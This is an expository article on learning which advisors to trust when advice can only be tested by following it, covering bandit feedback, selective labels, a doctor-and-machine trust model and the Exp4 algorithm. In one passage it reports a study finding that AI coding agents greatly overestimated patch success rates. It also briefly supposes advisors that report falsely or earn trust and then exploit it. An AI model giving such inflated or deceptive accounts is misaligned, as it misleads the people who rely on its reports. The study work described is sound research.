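# Learning which advisors to trust when testing advice means acting on it

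## When the only way to test advice is to follow it

Learning which advisors to trust is a problem in machine learning and decision theory. Someone must act repeatedly, several sources recommend what to do, and the quality of a recommendation shows only after somebody has followed it. A patient whose two doctors disagree faces this problem, as does a program choosing which of several other programs to obey. Most of the mathematics comes from the *multi-armed bandit*, a model named after a gambler facing several slot machines that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the model back to 1933 and the design of medical trials that would yield useful data while harming few patients.

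In 2023 a milk seller in Nairobi asked an AI business assistant over WhatsApp what else to stock. Otis, Clarke and colleagues reproduce the conversation in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The assistant suggested tea and coffee, cereals, bread, sweeteners, or other dairy products such as cheese and yoghurt. The seller chose dairy but could not find a reliable supplier, and customers did not take to the new products. The seller later wrote, "I tried yoghurts but didn't work." The assistant replied with five more ideas, the first of which was cheese making.

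The seller had to stock yoghurt to find out that it would not sell, and doing so gave no information about tea or bread. From here on, the seller is the *learner* and the assistant is an *advisor*, which can be any source of recommendations, such as a person, an AI system, a hypothesis or a learning algorithm. Stocking yoghurt was a *test*, a round in which the learner takes the action an advisor recommended and observes the outcome. A *promise* is the reward or success probability that the advisor states for its recommendation. The assistant made no promise, but suppose it had forecast 1,000 shillings of extra profit a week and the yoghurt had brought in 200. After one week the advisor's *record* would be −800, the 200 earned minus the 1,000 promised.

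Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give the definition in general form. If M is the set of rounds in which the learner tested an advisor, r<sub>t</sub> the reward in round t and p<sub>t</sub> the promise, the record after T rounds is

record(T) = Σ (r<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>), summed over the rounds t in M up to T.

Only tests enter the sum. An advisor whom nobody has followed has a record of zero, however wild its promises.

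*Overclaiming* means promising more than following the recommendation delivers on average. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured it in AI coding agents. Each agent received a software task and a finished patch by another agent built on the same model, then estimated the probability that the patch solved the task. Over 100 tasks, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. If each estimate is treated as a promise, and a solved task counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, then the records after 100 tests, total outcomes minus total promises, are −38, −55 and −34 respectively.

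*Exploration* is taking an action that looks worse now in order to learn from its outcome. *Regret* is the reward the best single advisor would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Regret is the usual measure of performance because it accounts for the difficulty of the situation. A learner whose advisors are all poor will earn little but can still have low regret.

The experiment involving the milk seller suggests how much the choice of advice can matter. Otis and colleagues gave the assistant to about half of 640 Kenyan business owners and sent the others static training guides. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero. According to Columbia Business School's summary, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well did over 15% better. The evidence for the gain is weaker than the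 evidence for the loss. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but the weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices or advertising more.

### Three kinds of feedback

Whether a test costs anything depends on what the learner would have seen without it.

A learner can test a weather forecast without acting on it. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so the learner can score ten forecasters every evening without following any of them. Slivkins calls this *full feedback* and gives the stock market as another example, since an investor who bought one stock can look up how all the others performed.

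A doctor who prescribes a drug sees how the patient fares on it, but never how the same patient would have fared on the alternative. This kind of feedback, where the learner sees the outcome only for the action taken, is called *bandit feedback*. To learn about the other drug, the doctor has to give it to some patient, and if it is the worse drug, that patient is worse off for it.

A bank finds out whether a borrower will repay a loan only if it grants the loan. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) builds its model of competing lenders on this feature, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice as further cases. The feedback in these cases is *one-sided*, meaning that the learner sees whether advice was right only after one of the two choices. Theorists also call this apple tasting. In *Self-Directed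 Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) describe a buyer at a fruit stall who learns whether an apple is good only by eating it.

A simple example shows how many more mistakes a buyer can make with one-sided feedback than with full feedback. There are 10,000 apples, 100 each of 100 varieties. All apples of a variety are alike, and at most one variety is good. With full feedback, the buyer can call every apple bad until proved wrong, and makes at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, a buyer who tries one apple of every variety may eat 100 bad apples, while one who skips even a single variety may miss 100 good ones. Even a buyer who randomises cannot guarantee an expected total below 50 mistakes. For families of rules like this one, Devale and colleagues prove that the unavoidable number of mistakes grows roughly as the square root of the number of apples.

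Testing advice under bandit or one-sided feedback means risking a bad decision. Under one-sided feedback, the learner also learns nothing from the cautious choice, so a lender who wants to know whether an advisor is too strict has to lend to people whom that advisor would refuse.

### Ways to test without acting

Given the cost, it makes sense to look for a way around the test. There are four in common use.

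One can run the advisor silently, recording its recommendations without acting on them. Hospitals do this in the silent trials that *AI as an intervention* recommends, and investors do it in paper trading. This works when the outcome would be the same whether or not anyone followed the advice, as with a forecast or a diagnosis that later tests confirm, but not when following the advice would have changed what happened. In that case, when the advisor disagrees with what was done, no one can observe what its recommendation would have led to. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* accordingly warns against treating a system that only ran alongside care as one that has shown a benefit.

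Past decisions are a second resource. If a clinic's records include patients who happened to get what the advisor recommends, their outcomes are evidence about the advisor, once they are reweighted to correct for how often each action occurred (importance weighting). This works only under two conditions. First, somebody must have taken the recommended action in comparable cases. Otherwise, as *DOLCE* (2025) points out, the data contain no information about its reward. Second, the people who made the decisions must not have relied on relevant information that is missing from the data. Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, illustrates this with a drug that makes patients gain weight only if they have a certain enzyme. Doctors saw lab results and prescribed the drug only to patients with the enzyme, but the lab results were never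 included in the dataset. In the data, everyone who takes the drug gains weight. In the general population, the drug would have no effect on patients who lack the enzyme, but nobody could discover this from that dataset alone, however large it was.

Simulation tests advice on a model of the world, and it fails when the model differs from the world in ways that affect the advisor's success. Developers often test AI customer-service agents on simulated customers, which are themselves language models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.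 On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, against 92.7 for people compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

Taufiq notes that validating a simulator on past data can show that it is wrong but can never certify that it is right when the decision-makers used unrecorded information. The same problem arose with the enzyme.

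That leaves checking the advisor's reasoning. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision maker only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. If an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, a person can trace the path in seconds without solving the maze. If it reports that a defendant will reoffend and highlights the features that weighed most, the person learns how the system reached its answer but still cannot tell whether the answer is right. The paper tabulates 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them the explanation allowed a check, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the others the pair had no such advantage. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Most advice about what to do in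 an uncertain world is more like the prediction about the defendant than the path through the maze. The milk seller, for example, could not have verified that customers would buy yoghurt by checking an advisor's reasoning about it.

### A small example

Suppose none of the four is available. A learner has 1,000 rounds, each ending in success (1) or failure (0), and a familiar option with a success rate of 0.5. Advisor A promises a success rate of 0.9 but delivers 0.4. Advisor B promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6. The learner knows what the advisors promise but not what they deliver. The familiar option counts as a third advisor that always recommends the usual thing.

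| What the learner does | Expected total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Follows B throughout | 600 | 0 |
| Tests A and B 35 times each, then follows the one that did better | about 585 | about 15 |
| Tests A and B 185 times each, then follows the one that did better | about 563 | about 37 |
| Keeps to the familiar option | 500 | 100 |
| Follows the highest promise (A) throughout | 400 | 200 |

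Trusting whichever advisor promises the most is the worst policy in the table. It yields 100 less than ignoring all advice and 200 less than following B.

Never testing also loses 100, though the loss is easier to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, found the same pattern among London commuters. A strike in February 2014 closed part of the Underground and made many people try another route to work. The University of Cambridge reported that about one in 20 of the regular commuters affected kept their new route, and the time they saved in the long run outweighed the time everyone lost during the strike. The Tube map, an advisor in this case, may have contributed to their poor choice of routes before the strike, since commuters in the areas where it distorts distances most were more likely to switch.

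Ranking two advisors reliably takes more tests than most people would guess. After five tests of each advisor, A looks at least as good as B about 37% of the time. Slivkins uses Hoeffding's inequality to find how many tests are enough. Under this inequality, the average of N independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its true mean by ε or more with probability at most e<sup>−2Nε²</sup>, and the same bound holds for falling short. A's average can match or exceed B's only if A's is at least 0.1 too high or B's is at least 0.1 too low. Each has probability at most e<sup>−0.02N</sup>, so the chance of a wrong ranking is at most 2e<sup>−0.02N</sup>, which falls to 5% at N = 185. This bound holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, but when each test simply succeeds or fails, a direct calculation gives only about 35 tests of each advisor.

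A learner needs far fewer tests to discover that A exaggerates. If A really succeeded nine times in ten, it would have four or fewer successes only about once in 7,000 sets of ten tests, yet A averages four. A learner who compares each advisor's results with what that advisor promised can therefore drop A long before it could confidently rank A against B.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on how many rounds remain. Testing each advisor 35 times is impossible with 20 rounds left, but even 185 tests of each would take up only a tiny fraction of a million rounds. Slivkins analyses a learner who tests two options N times each and then commits to the better-looking one for the rest of T rounds. Testing adds at most N to the learner's regret, and each later round adds at most something on the order of √(log T / N). The two totals are about equal when N is near T<sup>2/3</sup>(log T)<sup>1/3</sup>,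 and total regret then grows no faster than that. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, even though the learner starts out knowing nothing about either option.

The example makes the learner's problem easier in three ways. First, only one advisor overclaims. A learner who faces hundreds of overclaiming advisors and always tests the one promising the most may spend most of its tests on those who exaggerate most. Second, the advisors do not react to the learner. An advisor with something to gain can report falsely, or behave well until the learner trusts it and then exploit that trust. Third, a bad test lowers the reward of only one round, but an operation, a bankruptcy or a leaked secret can lower the reward of every round that follows.

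## Why acting on current beliefs can stop learning

The learner in the small example set aside a fixed number of rounds for tests. A simpler learner is *myopic*, meaning that it does whatever looks best in the present round, so it tests an advisor only when following that advisor looks best. Suppose it knows that the familiar option succeeds half the time but knows nothing about advisor B, so it starts by treating every success rate for B between 0 and 1 as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, B's expected success rate after s successes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The learner follows B as long as this is at least 0.5.

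B succeeds 60% of the time, yet the learner will probably give up on it. The learner's expected success rate for B drops below 0.5 as soon as B's failures outnumber its successes, which eventually happens with probability 0.4/0.6, or two in three. From then on the learner takes the familiar option and learns nothing more about B, so its opinion of B never changes. Its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is about 66, compared with about 15 for the learner who tested A and B 35 times each.

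Every update in this example is correct. The learner goes wrong by dropping B on weak evidence, because it then gets no more evidence about B. Economists call this *incomplete learning*, and it can happen even to a learner who plans ahead. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses among a fixed set of prices and values later profits less than earlier ones. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he showed that even the optimal policy may never reveal the truth about demand, because at some point another experiment costs more today than its discounted future benefit. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that optimal learning is complete without discounting.

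More initial data helps less than one might expect. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study myopic learners who start with N test results for each of two options. If the options' success rates differ by less than about 1/√N, the probability that no learner ever chooses the better option afterwards is at least of order 1/√N. Starting with a hundred times as many results lowers this bound only by a factor of ten.

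Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show that for any finite set of possible worlds, the myopic rule fails exactly when the true world has a *decoy*. A decoy is another possible world in which an action that is actually inferior would be the best one and would pay the same as it does in the true world. In the example, the decoy is a world where B succeeds 40% of the time. The familiar option succeeds half the time in both worlds, so a learner who sticks to it can never tell them apart. If the learner knew that the two success rates added up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because observing the familiar option would reveal B's rate.

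### The doctor and the machine

A person supervising a machine can stop learning about it in a different way. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who decides for each successive patient whether to perform a biopsy. Her machine is either better or worse than she is. She knows how accurate each type would be but not which type she has, and b is her current probability that it is the better one.

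1. A share p of patients need a biopsy. The doctor forms her own judgement and the machine makes a recommendation. Either can be wrong.
2. She combines the two by Bayes' rule, giving the machine more weight the higher b is. She performs the biopsy if the probability that the patient needs it is at least r.
3. If she performs it, she finds out whether the machine was right and updates b.
4. If she does not, she finds out nothing and leaves b as it was.

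Suppose the better machine has a hit rate of 0.9, meaning that it recommends 90% of the biopsies that patients need, and also a correct-rejection rate of 0.9, meaning that it advises against 90% of the ones they do not need. Both rates are 0.7 for the worse machine and 0.8 for the doctor. The accuracy she expects of her machine is then a = 0.7 + 0.2b. When the two disagree, the odds that the patient needs a biopsy are

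doctor yes, machine no: p/(1 − p) × 0.8/0.2 × (1 − a)/a

doctor no, machine yes: p/(1 − p) × 0.2/0.8 × a/(1 − a)

and she goes ahead if the odds are at least r/(1 − r). With p = 0.3 and r = 0.4, she acts on her own "yes" against the machine's "no" only while b is at most 0.10. She accepts the machine's "yes" against her own "no" only once b reaches 0.81. In between she performs a biopsy only when both favour it. The model requires that she would always defer to a machine she knew to be better and always override one she knew to be worse. The example meets this condition, because both thresholds lie between 0 and 1.

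The evolution of her belief is easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale, L = log(b/(1 − b)). A verified hit is 0.9/0.7 times as likely from the better machine, so it adds 0.25 to L. A verified false alarm is three times as likely from the worse machine and subtracts 1.10. One false alarm therefore cancels about 4.4 hits. L is a random walk, but an unusual one, because her current belief determines which patients have a biopsy and so which recommendations she can check. If the machine is in fact the better type, the average steps at p = 0.3 are these:

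| Her belief b | She performs a biopsy when | Average change in L per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | she favours it | +0.044 |
| Between 0.10 and 0.81 | both favour it | +0.039 |
| 0.81 or more | the machine favours it | −0.009 |

When her belief is in the middle range, her own judgement screens out most of the machine's false alarms, so its verified record looks excellent and her belief rises. Once she trusts the machine enough to follow it alone, she sees all its false alarms. The machine then gets only about 3.9 hits per false alarm, fewer than the 4.4 needed to keep her belief from falling, so her belief drops back. This cycle repeats forever, and she regularly overrules a machine that is better than she is.

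de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the outcome depends on the average step when she follows the machine. If α and β are the actual machine's hit and correct-rejection rates, and the subscripts B and W mark the rates of the better and worse types, this step is

p α log(α<sub>B</sub>/α<sub>W</sub>) − (1 − p)(1 − β) log((1 − β<sub>W</sub>)/(1 − β<sub>B</sub>)).

It rises with p because hits become more common when more patients need a biopsy. In the example, it crosses zero at p ≈ 0.33 for the better machine and at p ≈ 0.65 for the worse one.

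| The machine is | If p is at or below the cut-off | If p is above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Better (cut-off 0.33) | She wavers forever | She learns that it is better |
| Worse (cut-off 0.65) | She learns that it is worse | She becomes certain, but may be certain of the wrong answer |

The bottom right cell shows the more dangerous failure. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.7, both thresholds are at b = 0.5, so the doctor either follows the machine or ignores it. Even the worse machine produces 5.4 hits for every false alarm, so while she follows it, her belief that it is the better one tends to rise. If she has the worse machine but starts out 90% sure that it is the better one, she has at least an even chance of following it for good, by a standard bound on random walks.

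The doctor's one mistake is to ignore the cases she could not verify. At p = 0.3 the better machine recommends a biopsy for 34% of patients and the worse one for 42%, so in the long run she could identify her machine by counting its recommendations. In the online appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who also applies Bayes' rule to unverified cases always learns the machine's type. In the example, giving those cases only about a tenth of their proper weight is enough to recognise the better machine at p = 0.3, and about a fifth is enough to reject the worse one at p = 0.7.

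Counting recommendations works only if the doctor knows how many patients need a biopsy and how often each type of machine errs. The model assumes she knows both, but a doctor with a new machine and a changing mix of patients may not.

Mistrusting the machine can help or harm the doctor. If she counts each of its errors as 1.3 times the evidence it really is, then at p = 0.7 she is certain to reject the worse machine and would still come to accept the better one. At p = 0.3, if she counts each error as more than about 2.1 times the evidence it really is, she ends up certain that the better machine is worse. But a doctor without this bias can also overrule a better machine forever, so overruling is not in itself a sign of algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on machines), as ESMT Berlin (2023) pointed out.

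### A seller who uses all the evidence

A myopic learner can stop learning even if it uses every observation. Harrison and colleagues were interested in how lenders price car loans and credit cards. These lenders commonly estimate demand by Bayesian methods and then charge the price that looks best. The paper studies a seller who knows that one of two hypotheses about demand is true. In one example, the probability of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9 × price if demand is steep and 0.8 − 0.3 × price if it is flat. The best price is 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat.

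At a price of 1, a sale has a 50% chance under both hypotheses, so the seller learns nothing from the customer's decision about which is true. A myopic seller charges this price when it believes demand is flat with probability two-thirds. Harrison and colleagues prove that in the linear case the seller's belief can approach two-thirds but never cross it. If the seller starts at 50%, its belief always converges to two-thirds when demand is flat, and does so half the time when demand is steep. The seller therefore fails to learn in three cases out of four, and in those cases it keeps losing 6% to 8% of its possible revenue.

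The two hypotheses are the advisors here, and the seller tests both with every sale. The tests fail because the seller's belief is split between the hypotheses, and the price that looks best under that belief is the one price at which both predict the same demand. This does not happen with every pair of demand curves. In another example from the same paper, the price that looks best jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes, skipping the uninformative price, and the myopic seller learns quickly.

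### Learning from decisions already made

Past decisions can stand in for tests, but one-sided feedback leaves gaps in them too. A court can see whether a released defendant committed another offence, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the same gap in data on diagnosis. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this *selective labels* problem in 2017. They showed that outcomes produced by existing human decisions can severely limit what anyone can learn about different decisions. Medical statisticians had studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. If only selected patients get the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can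 be wrong.

Suppose a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them reoffended. An algorithm would also have released 70, but it would have jailed ten of the people the judge released and released ten the judge jailed. Six of the ten people it would have jailed reoffended, which leaves 8 reoffenders among the 60 people both would have released. The algorithm's total would therefore have been between 8 and 18, depending on how many of its other ten releases reoffended. We can't tell from the court's data whether the algorithm is better than the judge, because the judge jailed those ten people.

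If the judge, like the doctors in the enzyme example, relied on information missing from the data, the data alone give only a range for how well an algorithm would do, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows. Narrowing that range takes further assumptions. Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, used what *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes as instrumental variables. An instrumental variable, such as the chance assignment of a lenient or a strict judge, affects the outcome only through the decision. Lenient judges in effect explore without intending to, because they release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, which reveals how those people behave. There is still no such evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would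 jail.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the experts' choice as evidence of the missing outcome in cases where experts reliably make the same choice. This is reasonable when the experts are known to be good, but it is a poor way to test an advisor who disagrees with them, because it assumes the experts are right in the disputed cases.

### What deliberate exploration repairs

One-sided feedback slows learning, but it seldom makes learning impossible for someone willing to take risks. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long began the theory of apple tasting, which measures the delay. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) consider a learner who knows that some rule in a given family is always right. With full feedback, the number of mistakes the learner must expect over T rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. One-sided feedback adds a middle case,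 which includes the fruit stall with at most one good variety, where the number of mistakes grows as √T.

Raman and colleagues also answer a question that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long left open, about families in which no rule is always right. If a learner can make its average regret shrink toward zero with full feedback, it can also do so with one-sided feedback, though it has to taste some apples that it expects to be bad. Devale and colleagues cite an upper bound on total regret of order √(dT log T), where d is the Littlestone dimension, roughly the number of mistakes that an opponent could force with full feedback if one of the rules were perfect.

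The seller needs very little exploration, as long as the experimental price helps distinguish the hypotheses. Harrison and colleagues add one rule: when the probability of flat demand is within 0.3 of two-thirds, the seller charges 0.50 instead of the price that looks best. In simulations with 2,000 customers, the total loss from not knowing demand equaled the expected revenue from about four customers. When the experimental price was 1, which is uninformative, the loss equaled the expected revenue from 144.

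The doctor can learn more about the machine by not following it for a while. She decides by her own judgement and notes the machine's recommendation each time she performs a biopsy. She then sees its misses as well as its false alarms, and de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief converges to the truth whatever p is. This amounts to a silent trial, during which she forgoes whatever a better machine would have added.

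Enough optimism can also keep a learner from getting stuck on a bad option. An optimistic learner judges each option by the top of a confidence interval, the average so far plus √(η/n) after n tests, so options with fewer tests get a larger bonus. Banihashem and colleagues show that for any fixed η a positive probability of permanent failure remains, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. If η grows with the logarithm of T, regret grows only logarithmically. When many people share one set of results, a small fraction of optimists can do most of the exploring for everyone else.

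Slivkins, Xu and Zuo find that the myopic rule can succeed when cases differ enough and rewards depend on their features in a simple way, such as linearly. A treatment that looks worse for most patients may look better for a few, and the results from those few then improve estimates for the rest. Variety is not enough if results from some cases can't be used to predict others.

### Why high stakes discourage exploration

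The doctor could also learn by performing biopsies on patients whom both she and the machine would leave alone. With p = 0.3 and b = 0.8, she would perform about 57 unnecessary biopsies for every necessary one, which would be hard to justify to the patients. De Véricourt and Gurkan say she concentrates on the best choice for the case at hand because the stakes are high.

Regret adds up rewards over all rounds, which makes sense if one person lives through all of them, but each patient lives through only one. An extra test of advisor B after a first failure lowers the expected success rate in that round from 1/2 to 1/3, and the patient in that round doesn't benefit later from what the test reveals. Slivkins and colleagues note that people may consider this unfair, since later users receive most of the benefit. A platform also cannot force users to explore when they choose for themselves.

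Caution does not solve this problem. Pessimistic learners judge each option by the lower end of its confidence interval, which penalises the options they have tested least. Banihashem and colleagues interpret this as a form of risk aversion and find that pessimists fail about as often as unbiased myopic learners, no matter how strong the pessimism. A doctor who is cautious in this way may protect her current patient but keep following the worse advisor for every later one.

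People who face the same choice several times have a selfish reason to explore, but it is too weak to guarantee that they learn. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each make a fixed number of decisions, see all earlier results and incur a small penalty for every try. A user might be asking an AI system for several drafts of a CV or making many short trips with a driving assistant. Learning still fails with positive probability, whether users care about their total reward, their best result or, if they cannot tolerate a single mistake, their worst. The paper concludes that someone other than the users has to bring about the exploration.

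## Learning from one action about many advisors

A learner needs to explore less when one test gives evidence about several advisors. If forty of a hundred advisors tell the milk seller to stock yoghurt and the seller tries it for a week, poor yoghurt sales are evidence against all forty.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this observation into a learning rule called Exp4. The name stands for exploration, exploitation, exponentiation and experts, "expert" being the usual word for an advisor in this literature. The paper's motivating example is a sender who repeatedly chooses a route for data across a network, where how well each route performs may follow no stable pattern. The paper therefore allows the rewards to be any numbers between 0 and 1, in any order, as long as they do not depend on what the learner does. This means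 that an advisor who has been right for months may start being wrong.

### One round by hand

Exp4 is easiest to follow in terms of *losses*. The loss in a round is 1 minus the reward, so 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. The learner gives every advisor a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and goes through five steps in each round:

1. For each action, add up the weights of the advisors who recommend it. The sum is the action's probability.
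2. Draw an action with these probabilities, take it and observe its loss.
3. Divide the loss by the action's probability.
4. Charge the result to every advisor who recommended that action, and charge the others nothing.
5. Multiply each weight by e<sup>−λ × charge</sup>, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The number λ is the *learning rate*, which sets how strongly one result changes the weights.

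Suppose the milk seller can stock yoghurt, tea or bread, has four advisors and uses λ = 0.5. The probability of choosing yoghurt is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, while tea has probability 0.4 and bread 0.1. The seller draws yoghurt, which sells badly, with a loss of 0.8. The estimated loss for yoghurt is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

| Advisor | Recommends | Weight before | Charge | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | 0.40 | 0 | 0.55 |
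| 2 | Yoghurt | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Yoghurt | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Bread | 0.10 | 0 | 0.14 |

Advisor 4 gained weight although nobody tried bread. A bad result for one action moves weight towards the advisors who recommended something else, so the learner keeps exploring without setting rounds aside for it. The original version of the rule works with rewards and also takes an action completely at random in a small share of rounds. Auer and colleagues were concerned that the learner would otherwise miss an action that starts badly and improves later. Slivkins shows that the version with losses doesn't need these random rounds, because every advisor always keeps some weight.

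### Why the learner divides by the probability

Without the division, advisors with popular recommendations would be penalized more in total, because the seller tests their advice more often. In a hundred repeats of the same round, the seller would try tea about 40 times and bread about 10, so advisor 1 would be penalized four times as much as advisor 4 even if tea and bread had the same loss.

Dividing by the probability corrects this exactly. Suppose bread would have a loss of 0.6 and the seller stocks it with probability 0.1. If the seller stocks bread, it estimates advisor 4's loss as 0.6/0.1 = 6. Otherwise, it estimates the loss as 0. The average estimate is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6, which is the true loss. The same is true for any action with probability q and loss ℓ, since q × ℓ/q = ℓ. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. This is the same importance weighting that lets an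 analyst judge an advisor from past decisions, but here the learner knows the probabilities because it chose them.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one round. Advisor 4's charge averages 0.6, but in each round it is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If bread had a probability of 0.01, the charge would be 0 or 60, with a standard deviation of about 6. At λ = 0.5, a single charge of 6 would cut advisor 4's weight by 95% after one mediocre week of bread sales. A learner who faces many rounds therefore needs a much smaller λ.

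### What Exp4 guarantees

Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, give a short proof that covers Exp4 as a limiting case. With N advisors, K actions and T rounds, the expected regret is at most

ln N / λ + λKT/2.

The term ln N / λ is the extra loss from not knowing at the start which advisor is best. The best advisor begins with a weight of only 1/N, and a small λ shifts weight towards it slowly. The other term is the extra loss from noise, which a large λ amplifies.

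The extra loss caused by noise in the estimates depends on the number of actions, not the number of advisors. If an action has probability q, the estimated loss for the advisors who recommend it is at most 1/q when the action is taken and zero otherwise, so its square averages at most q × 1/q² = 1/q. This bound is large for a rare action, but the advisors who recommend that action hold only a share q of the weight. Each action therefore adds at most q × 1/q = 1 to the weighted average of the squared estimates, and K actions add at most K.

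The sum of the two terms is smallest when λ = √(2 ln N / (KT)), and it then equals

√(2TK ln N).

| Actions K | Advisors N | Rounds T | Regret at most | Share of a reward unit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 526 | 5% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 743 | 7% |
| 30 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,662 | 17% |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 5,257 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 53% |

In the first row λ is about 0.018, so a charge of 6 cuts an advisor's weight by only 10%. Going from 100 advisors to 10,000 raises the bound by 41%, whereas ten times as many actions more than triple it. The guarantee is nearly useless over a short run, as the last row shows.

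If the learner assigned each test's loss to only one advisor, rather than to every advisor who recommended the action, it would in effect face 100 slot machines instead of three, and the same formula would give a bound of 3,035 instead of 526. With full feedback, it could assign every advisor its true loss without dividing by anything, and the same argument would give √(2T ln N), or about 303. Seeing only one of the three outcomes therefore raises the bound by a factor of √3.

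A learner can do much better than the bound when its advisors' success rates stay the same from round to round. For the small example with advisors A and B and the familiar option over 1,000 rounds, the formula gives 81, while testing A and B 35 times each gave a regret of about 15. That plan relied on the rates staying the same, which Exp4 does not require. The bound is on regret averaged over the learner's random draws, so an unlucky run can exceed it. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) presents *Exp4.P*, a variant whose bound holds with high probability.

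Matching the best single advisor is a modest goal if one advisor is best in spring and another in summer. Since extra advisors raise the bound so little, the learner can add invented ones. Slivkins treats every schedule of switches between advisors as an additional advisor. With 100 advisors, 10,000 rounds and up to five switches, there are at most 10<sup>32</sup> schedules, and the bound is about 2,100, or 0.21 reward units per round. Running Exp4 on all these schedules is impractical because it updates every weight in every round, and no computer can store 10<sup>32</sup> weights. For switches between fixed actions, Auer and colleagues found a much faster rule with nearly the same guarantee.

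The learner's choices can also leak private information if they are public. If a clinic chooses treatments this way, each choice depends on how earlier patients fared and may reveal something about them. *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* (Asi, Raman and Talwar, 2025) presents the first rules for expert advice that limit this leak. One has regret of order √(KT log N) × log(KT)/ε, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy.

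### How much better any rule could do

For more than twenty years after Exp4 appeared, nobody knew exactly what regret the best possible rule could guarantee in the worst case. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a simple way to make the problem hard. With three actions and 81 advisors, for example, the rounds are divided into four periods, and in each period one action is slightly better than the other two. There are 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 ways to pick one action for each period, and each advisor follows a different one, so exactly one advisor is right throughout. The learner still has to find the best action from scratch four times. In general, this argument gives ln N / ln K periods and a regret of at least order √(KT ln N / ln K), which is smaller than Exp4's bound by a factor of √(ln K).

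Researchers closed the gap by lowering the upper bound and raising the lower bound. McMahan and Streeter had noted in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that Exp4's bound is poor when actions outnumber advisors. Three doctors choosing among 1,000 drugs can recommend at most three of them to any one patient, but the bound depends on all 1,000. Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, studied a learner who can consult only some of the advisors in each round. When the learner consults all of them, Kale's approach has regret of order √(KT ln(N/K)) if there are clearly more advisors than actions, and √(NT) if there are fewer. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no rule can improve on this order if the learner must pick an advisor before seeing the recommendations, and conjectured the same for the ordinary problem. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025)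 proved the conjecture in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*.

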